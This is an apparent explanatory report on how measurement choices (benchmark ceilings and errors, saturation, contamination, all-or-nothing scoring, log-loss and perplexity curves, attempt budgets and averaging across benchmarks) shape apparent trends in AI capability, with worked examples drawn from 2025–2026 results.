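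Designers may not know where a benchmark's ceiling is. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI estimated, when it released FrontierMath, that 7% of the problems had errors. In June 2026 it published a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could have got credit for those 19 of the original 50 problems, the ceiling on the original Tier 4 was 62%.

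Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version of the benchmark, while their ranking stayed similar. A trend line that combines old and new scores would therefore include a jump caused by the correction.

Programming benchmarks can have the same problem, because the tests that check an answer may reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem accept only programs that contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mention. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that failed all of them could score at most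 84%.

### Benchmarks as sensors

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, argue that each benchmark measures capability precisely over some range and poorly outside it, because weak models fail almost everything and strong models pass almost everything. Similarly, a kitchen scale works well for flour but can't weigh a grain of salt or a car.

They borrow the S-curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. A model with capability *C* has the expected score

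*s* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%, and α determines how steep the curve is. The slope at any point is α*s*(1 − *s*). Actual scores scatter around this curve, and dividing the scatter by the slope turns it into uncertainty about capability:

uncertainty in *C* = (scatter in *s*) / (α*s*(1 − *s*)).

In Ihle and Bynke's fit for FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because the curve is flatter there. Its slope is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score, and this falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0475 at 95%. The same scatter in scores therefore produces about five times the uncertainty in ECI. At 99%, the uncertainty would be 19 ECI points, more than the index has been gaining in a year.

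Ihle and Bynke warn against taking the exact values seriously. They assume the same scatter everywhere, but real scores vary less near the ends, so their fit overstates the uncertainty there. The fit also dates from before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on the corrected Tier 4 of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. On the old curve, those scores imply ECIs of about 169 and 180, but the actual values, from Epoch AI's *AI in math*, were 162 and 166. The likely reason for the gap is that the corrections made the benchmark easier, so the curve needs to be fitted again.

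A benchmark's designer partly controls the width of its sensitive range. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but very little elsewhere. Spreading the same number of questions over many difficulty levels widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the measurements are noisier.

No single benchmark in Epoch AI's mathematics data covers the whole period. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Each model was close to the maximum score on one benchmark while still far below it on a harder one.

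### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best score on MMLU rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, then only to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. AI companies have since stopped reporting it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, which was built as a harder replacement. The best model at its launch in early 2025 scored 13.4%. The University of Sydney (2026) gave the top score as 38.3% by January 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* later listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%.

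Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose much faster. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. A score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

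ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. AI Benchmark Ticker's *Progress across reasoning, coding, science, and job displacement* records that leading language models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. Less than six months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but only in one of two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. The best score in the standard set-up was 62.7%, so whether Astra had saturated the benchmark depended on which set-up was used.

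These benchmarks are famous and may not be typical. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score seen so far. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but still well short of the ceiling.

The study's saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as we would expect if more questions make smaller differences visible. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those over five years old against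 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. For example, if the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%, their method treats the benchmark as having 100 questions and gives an index of 0.70, which is high saturation. Using all 10,000 questions gives an index of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated was similar. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

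A saturated benchmark is weak evidence that models have reached a limit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra, which had almost nothing left to gain on Tier 4, scored 3% on these conjectures.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the old recipe for benchmarks is obsolete. That recipe called for short, text-only tasks that are easy to mark and that human experts can do better than AI models. Designers of replacement benchmarks now have to give up at least one of those features, which takes more time and money.

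### The dispute over four exponential fits

In March 2026 two writers looked at the same four charts and drew opposite conclusions about AI progress. Mollick (2026), in *The Shape of the Thing*, wrote that AI abilities were improving exponentially and plotted results from four tests:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- GDPval, in which professionals compare AI work with that of human experts
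- Humanity's Last Exam
- Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles

All four report percentages. Mollick saw few signs of a slowdown, at least until models reached the top possible score.

That qualification is the main point of a reply, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*. The exponential curve for GDPval doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April and reach 200% by mid-December. But the score is the share of comparisons in which a model matches or beats the experts, so it cannot exceed 100%. On any benchmark with that limit, a score of 10% can double only 3.3 times.

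The reply also found problems well below the ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, the latest eight models all scored below the fitted curve, which had already reached 100% at the end of 2025. The GDPval curve was based on only five models, so almost any steepening curve would have fit. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, better scores partly reflected more spending. GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27.

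Later scores on Humanity's Last Exam support the reply. o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored the 13.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored the 38.3%. An exponential through those two points predicts about 80% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, while a straight line predicts about 56%. The model scored 55.5%. The three scores come from different testers, so the straight line's near-perfect match is partly luck, but the exponential's error is far too large for differences between testers to explain.

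The reply goes too far, however, when it reads the GPQA Diamond chart as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. Suppose that capability rises at a constant rate and that the score follows the S-curve from the sensor model. The score then grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *ks*(1 − *s*),

where *k* is a constant. Dividing by *s* gives its proportional growth rate, *k*(1 − *s*). At a score of 5% this is 0.95*k*, which is hard to tell from an exponential. At 50% it has fallen to 0.5*k*, and at 95% to 0.05*k*. Capability rises steadily throughout, so the early "exponential" and the later "slowdown" both come from the benchmark.

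Later results on the other benchmarks support this explanation. Between March and September 2026, the best GPQA Diamond score rose only from 94% to 96%. Over the same period, models went from under 1% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and from 38% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, though part of the FrontierMath gain came from the corrections.

Scores can also level off far below 100%. When models can use tools such as web search, the best results on Humanity's Last Exam have barely moved, from 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, to 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's September comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in the same comparison, despite having the highest ECI at the time. The remaining questions may be faulty, unusually hard, or about things that developers have stopped prioritising, and we can't tell which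 from the plateau alone.

Later in 2026, Mollick made the stronger claim in One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots* that GDPval and two measures of task length were all rising faster than exponentially. Task length can rise this way because it has no upper limit, but GDPval can't for long while it is scored as a share of comparisons, because a score that starts at 83% can grow by a factor of only 1.2 before it reaches 100%.

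### Leaked questions

A raw score can also rise because models have seen the questions or answers during training, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the tasks, whatever their difficulty, its score is

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*F*(*c*).

Suppose each model in a series can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without memorising them. If the memorised share of the benchmark grows from 0% to 10%, 20% and 30% as copies of the questions spread online, the scores will be 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%. On a chart, this would look like steady progress even though the models' ability hasn't changed. The effect is smaller at high scores, where memorising 10% of the tasks adds only half a point to a score of 95%.

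OpenAI found strong evidence of contamination in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it.

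OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. AI Benchmark Ticker lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% that spring, about 10 points above the rough ceiling of 84%. Scores that high suggest models remember some solutions, although they might also guess what a badly written test expects, as a good programmer might.

Testing models on tasks too new to have appeared in their training data is one way to check for contamination. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on a version built from flaws dating from June to August 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The improvement from Sol to Astra is better supported, since both models faced the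 same new tasks.

Another check is to compare scores on tasks that a developer has seen with scores on tasks it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, but Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions. In the original Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems that OpenAI could see in full and 42% of the rest, a difference in the direction that contamination would cause. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see in full and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 48 problems, the Tier 4 comparison could miss even a fairly large effect.

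If leaks were the main cause of saturation, private benchmarks should last longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question. Keeping questions out of training data doesn't help if a model can look up the answers during the test. Zoom AI warns that search engines have indexed copies of Humanity's Last Exam, and its leaderboard marks the agents whose developers mention filtering out these copies.

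## How the scoring rule bends the curve

Changing how a benchmark's answers are scored can change the shape of its trend, even when the tasks stay the same. A scoring rule can require a perfect result or give partial credit, count successes or failures, and allow one attempt or ten. Each choice can make the same models appear to improve suddenly, steadily or hardly at all.

### All-or-nothing marking

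Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect result counts, the model passes with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. If every correct step earns a tenth of the credit, its average score is *p*. If the marker stops at the first mistake and counts the steps before it, the average is *p* + *p*<sup>2</sup> + … + *p*<sup>10</sup> steps.

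| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right | Credit for each correct step | Steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 80% | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 90% | 5.9 |

If these are five models released a year apart, giving credit for each step produces a straight line. All-or-nothing marking shows almost no gain in the first two years and a gain of 24 points in the last. The effect is stronger on longer tasks. On a task with 100 steps, a model with 90% accuracy per step almost never succeeds, but one with 99% accuracy succeeds 37% of the time.

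A logarithmic axis doesn't remove the distortion. The all-or-nothing scores grow by factors of 6.2, 4.7, 3.8 and 3.2, so progress appears to slow on that axis.

All-or-nothing marking also discards information. With 200 ten-step tasks, the weakest model in the table has an 82% chance of getting no task completely right, and the next weakest has a 30% chance. A tester could easily record 0% for both and conclude that nothing had changed. Marking the 2,000 individual steps would give scores of about 50% and 60%, each with a standard error of 1.1 points.

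Partial credit can even change a ranking. A model that gets nine of ten steps right on every task scores 90% with partial credit and 0% without it. Another model that completes half the tasks perfectly and gets every step of the rest wrong scores 50% either way.

The steps in real tasks are rarely independent, and models can correct their own mistakes. If a model with 80% accuracy per step corrects half its errors, its effective accuracy per step rises to 90%, and its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 35%. Better error correction can therefore look like a sudden improvement in the model's other abilities.

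### Emergent abilities

This arithmetic became central to a dispute about whether AI abilities appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. One example was simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Dangerous abilities might also appear this way.

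In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) suspected that the scoring rule was producing the sharp bends in capability curves. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect answer of *L* tokens is about *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*). As *p* rises, the chance of a perfect answer curves sharply upward, whereas the expected number of errors falls in a straight line.

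"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, using GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models grew, but the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer fell smoothly. Adding more questions also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero, which the original tests had been too short to detect.

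They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade and exact match. For one family of models, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they created an "emergent ability" on purpose by taking image models that improve gradually at reconstructing pictures and counting only reconstructions whose error fell below a cut-off.

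The reanalysis is strong evidence that a jump in an all-or-nothing score need not reflect a jump in the model's ability, but it does not prove that every ability develops smoothly. Researchers later trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same data. They compared the models' scores on 12 tasks with their log-loss, an average penalty that is larger when a model gives a lower probability to the text that actually came next. On some tasks, including MMLU, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold remained when they used the Brier score, which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring alone could not explain it.

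A further practical objection is that an almost correct answer is useless for many purposes. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a programmer may not be able to run a program with one missing bracket. For these users, the all-or-nothing curve is the relevant one, and the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improved steadily.

Users can be stricter than even an all-or-nothing scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, gives credit only for fixes that pass its automatic tests, but those tests leave out much of what a maintainer looks for. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 finding that maintainers of the software would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed.

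Tracking the individual steps therefore gives earlier warning of an ability, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs the success rate on the whole task.

### Error rates and odds near the ceiling

Even with all-or-nothing marking, we can report the results in several ways. Suppose that a model's score rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%:

| Score | Error rate | Odds of a correct answer |
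|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 39 to 1 |

The score gains 5 points and then 2.5, so progress appears to halve. The error rate halves each time, which looks like steady progress. The odds rise by 10 and then by 20, which looks like acceleration. All three columns contain the same information, because each is an order-preserving rescaling of the others once we reverse the direction of the error rate.

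Whether the raw score or the error rate is the better measure can depend on how the model is used. Suppose its accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. If a person checks 1,000 documents and corrects the model's errors, the number of corrections falls from 100 to 50 to 25. The second improvement saves half as much work as the first, and it also adds half as many points to the raw score. But if the model has to complete 20 such tasks in a row without help, its chance of completing them all rises from 12% to 36% to 60%. The two improvements are then almost equally valuable, which fits the error rate better because it halves each time.

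Error rates can mislead, however, because faulty questions make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, so that correct responses to them never get credit. The three scores become 88.2%, 93.1% and 95.6%. The measured error rate now falls by a factor of 1.7 and then 1.6, although the model's real error rate halved both times. A plot of measured error rates would therefore show a slowdown caused by mistakes in the answer key.

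On a small benchmark, a single answer can also change the odds sharply. GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of 41 questions correctly on FrontierMath Tier 4, which gives odds of 40 to 1. One more correct answer would have made the odds infinite, and one fewer would have cut them to 19.5 to 1.

### Log-loss and perplexity

Benchmarks mark finished answers, but log-loss grades every prediction a model makes while it reads a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do this for each token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

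*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, or 2.15 here, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

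Log-loss is precise because it gives a graded result for every token. A 200-question benchmark yields 200 scores, but a modest collection of documents yields millions of probabilities, so the average reflects improvements too small to change the score on any question. Log-loss also needs no grader and has no 100% ceiling, although it does have a floor because no model can predict text perfectly.

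A weakness of average loss is that it weights every token equally. In a 1,000-token medical note, the most important token may be the number that gives the dose. If a model's probability for that number rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.0022. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower it just as much. Loss is also unaffected by how a model divides its remaining probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option 30% and the other three 25%, 25% and 20% will choose correctly, while one that gives the right option 40% but a wrong one 45% will choose incorrectly, despite having a lower loss on the right answer.

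When an answer has to be perfect, a small change in loss can greatly change the chance of success. The probability that a model reproduces a particular text of *N* tokens is *e*<sup>−*NL*</sup>, where *L* is the average loss per token. Reducing *L* by 0.1 makes a perfect 10-token answer 2.7 times as likely and a perfect 100-token answer about 22,000 times as likely. The ten-step calculation uses the same formula with *N* = 10, since *p*<sup>10</sup> = *e*<sup>−10*L*</sup> when *L* = −ln *p*.

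Most useful tasks have many acceptable answers, so no general formula converts loss into success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### OpenAI's loss curve

AI companies mostly kept their loss measurements secret until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a series of them for OpenAI's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that training a model to predict text is the source of most of its intelligence, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Pachocki therefore wants AI developers to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards.

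The chart plots 13 models since GPT-3.5 by release date. OpenAI measured them all on the same small collection of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. It measured base models, which have completed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. They had not yet gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions.

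In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 points. Log-loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left a newer internal OpenAI model out of the fit.

The usual formula for pretraining predicts the opposite pattern:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*P*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>.

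Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other symbols are constants. If *P* and *D* grow by fixed factors each year, the part of the loss above *E* shrinks by smaller and smaller amounts. So, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A faster fall than this means OpenAI increased its resources more quickly, found better methods or data, or changed something else about its models or measurements.

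The figure of seven depends partly on how we fit the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten. The figure also depends on the comparison period. On the two fitted lines, OpenAI's loss has lately fallen only three to four times as fast as its average since 2022, because that average includes the recent burst.

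Changing the units can make the contrast larger, though switching from log-loss to perplexity makes little difference. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Plotting the logarithm of *L* − *E*, the part of the loss that better models could still remove, would raise the acceleration in OpenAI's data above sevenfold, because equal reductions in loss become larger shares of the removable part as it shrinks. If *E* is 0.3 and the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4, the removable part falls by a third and then by half. The exact acceleration depends on *E*, which nobody knows for this collection of code.

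Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model's penalties on a file add up to 200. If its tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, the log-loss is 0.8. If the tokens were longer and the file had only 200, the log-loss would be 1.0, although the model predicted the file equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would avoid the problem.

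In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would hide some of the progress made in 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The missing correction alone would not explain the steep fall two years later. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

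### A different text, a different trend

A log-loss trend depends on the text used to measure it. *Paloma* (2023) measured language models on many sources of text and found that they did not improve at the same rate on all of them. Three models trained only on web pages had high perplexity on some other sources, including a collection of code in 100 programming languages. Their perplexity on some sources sometimes rose as training continued. A chart based on one of those sources could show a model getting worse while a chart based on web pages showed it getting better.

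OpenAI's choice of its own code has advantages. The code is private, so leaks are less likely, and software is commercially important. But a company that adds more code to its training data will probably lower its loss on code, even if the model gets no better at law or medicine. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous decisions that could still produce gains.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided fixed-text loss for this reason and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, accepting noisier results. They trained small models with different combinations of training methods and public datasets from various years between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training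 run, but if data matter as much at OpenAI, its loss curve may partly reflect how closely its training data came to resemble its own code.

The forum user gw (2026) offers another plausible explanation for the timing in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. In this account, OpenAI's model codenamed Spud, released around March 2026, combined two years of accumulated research, and later models used computing power that was already available before there was a successful recipe. The steep line would then reflect a one-off recovery and be a poor guide to 2027. The data fit this account well, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

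In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so we can't compare the curves directly.

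### Why the benchmarks did not show the same break

If performance had improved mainly because of better prediction, other capability metrics should also have turned upwards in early 2026. METR finds no matching break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

Among earlier models, capability had already risen without a matching fall in loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. A chart of pretraining loss would show almost no progress between them. Kaplan likewise argues that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing the loss.

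On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in some years and from prediction in others, which would explain why the ECI rose steadily while the loss curve bent. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its full reports. For now, the loss data support at most the conclusion that OpenAI's base models began improving much faster at predicting the company's code, not that AI as a whole began improving seven times as fast.

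### Attempts and computing budget

The hypothesis depends on how much text a benchmark lets a model write, which is one part of the budget that a tester has to set. Another is the number of attempts. If a model solves each task with probability *p*, and counts as successful when any of *k* independent attempts works, its expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Here are four models whose chance of success doubles each year:

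| Year | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 3 | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 4 | 40% | 92% | 99% |

The models are the same in both columns, but their progress accelerates when they get one attempt, with yearly gains of 5, 10 and 20 points, and slows when they get ten, with gains of about 25, 24 and 10 points.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which weakens the effect. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the others. It scores 20% with one attempt, like the model in year 3, but ten attempts raise its score only to about 50%, not 89%. We therefore can't convert a published single-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without results for individual tasks.

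Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. A mathematician can submit ten proofs to a program that checks them, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses still has to choose. Some users need every attempt to work. A model with a 90% chance of handling a daily task correctly has only a 35% chance of doing so ten days in a row.

Computing power can change a trend in a similar way. Suppose a model's score rises by 8 points with every tenfold increase in computing power per question. If testers increase the budget tenfold every year, the chart will rise by 8 points a year even if they test the same model each time. Testers can avoid this by holding the budget fixed, but they must decide whether to fix dollars or tokens. A fixed dollar budget buys more tokens as prices fall, so the trend will include gains from cheaper computing that a fixed token budget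 would exclude.

Epoch AI found a possible example when it tested whether progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. Three of its four metrics accelerated. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2. This benchmark asks models to write working machine-learning code, with only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. With one benchmark, it is hard to separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the tasks. A direct test would run the same models on the same tasks under several budgets and compare the trends.

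## What averaging several benchmarks does to a trend

Single benchmarks saturate, and each covers only a few kinds of task, so many researchers report an average over several. Averaging also reduces noise. If four benchmarks each have a standard error of 3 points and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 1.5 points. But someone has to choose the weights, the averaging rule and when to replace an old benchmark, and each choice can change the shape of the trend.

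### Weights

Suppose the best models of four successive years get these scores in two domains:

| Year | Domain X | Domain Y | Equal weights | 80% on X | 80% on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 22.5 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | 57.5 | 47 | 68 |

With equal weights, progress is nearly a straight line. With 80% of the weight on X, the yearly gains are 8, 10 and 17 points, so progress accelerates. With 80% on Y, the gains are 17, 10 and 8, so progress slows. The weights change the shape of the trend but can't change the ranking, because every model beats the previous one in both domains.

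The gain in an average is the weighted average of the gains in its parts. If the yearly gains are growing in every part, they will grow in the average too, whatever the weights. Here they are growing in X and shrinking in Y, so whether the average speeds up depends on the weights. Because an average can speed up while one of its components slows down, it helps to plot the components separately before concluding that AI in general is speeding up.

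The stated weights can be misleading, because a saturated benchmark has almost no influence on the trend even when its weight stays the same. If two models score 96% and 98% on one benchmark and 30% and 70% on another, the second model's equally weighted average is 21 points higher, and 20 of those points come from the second benchmark.

Dropping benchmarks can also change a trend while barely changing the ranking of models, so a stable ranking is weak evidence of a stable trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for quality, as measured by benchmark scores. Zhu then excluded the benchmarks that an audit had flagged for contamination. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the originally estimated fall of 0.73 log points a year.

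One way to justify weights is to tie them to a particular use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes indexes for different professions and weights each capability by how often it comes up in that profession's work. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% of the weight to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

### Adding up S-curves

A single benchmark tends to produce an S-curve, but an average of several can produce almost any rising shape, depending on how the benchmarks' difficulties are spaced.

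Suppose capability rises by one level a year, and each benchmark follows the S-curve from the sensor model with α = 1. *D* is again the level at which a model scores 50%. Here are the average scores for three sets of four benchmarks:

| Level | Even spacing (*D* = 2, 4, 6, 8) | Mostly easy (*D* = 2, 3, 4, 8) | Mostly hard (*D* = 2, 6, 7, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| 3 | 26% | 38% | 20% |
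| 4 | 38% | 53% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 6 | 62% | 73% | 47% |
| 7 | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| 8 | 84% | 87% | 78% |

All three columns use the same models. With even spacing, the average rises by 10 to 12 points a year and looks almost straight, because whenever one benchmark starts to flatten, the next is already climbing. The mostly easy set gains about 15 points a year at first and 7 at the end, while the mostly hard set does the opposite.

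Each benchmark's score rises from 0% to 100% once, so the average of *n* benchmarks with midpoints *d* levels apart rises by about 1/(*nd*) per level in the middle of the range. For the even set this is 1/8, or 12.5 points, close to the 12 in the table. The average rises faster where midpoints are close together than where they are far apart. If the gaps are very wide compared with the S-curves, the average rises in steps and flattens after each benchmark saturates.

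A straight line in an average score could thus mean that capability is rising steadily through evenly spaced benchmarks, or that it is speeding up while the gaps between benchmarks get wider. We can't tell which from the average alone, because both produce the same scores.

### Four averaging rules

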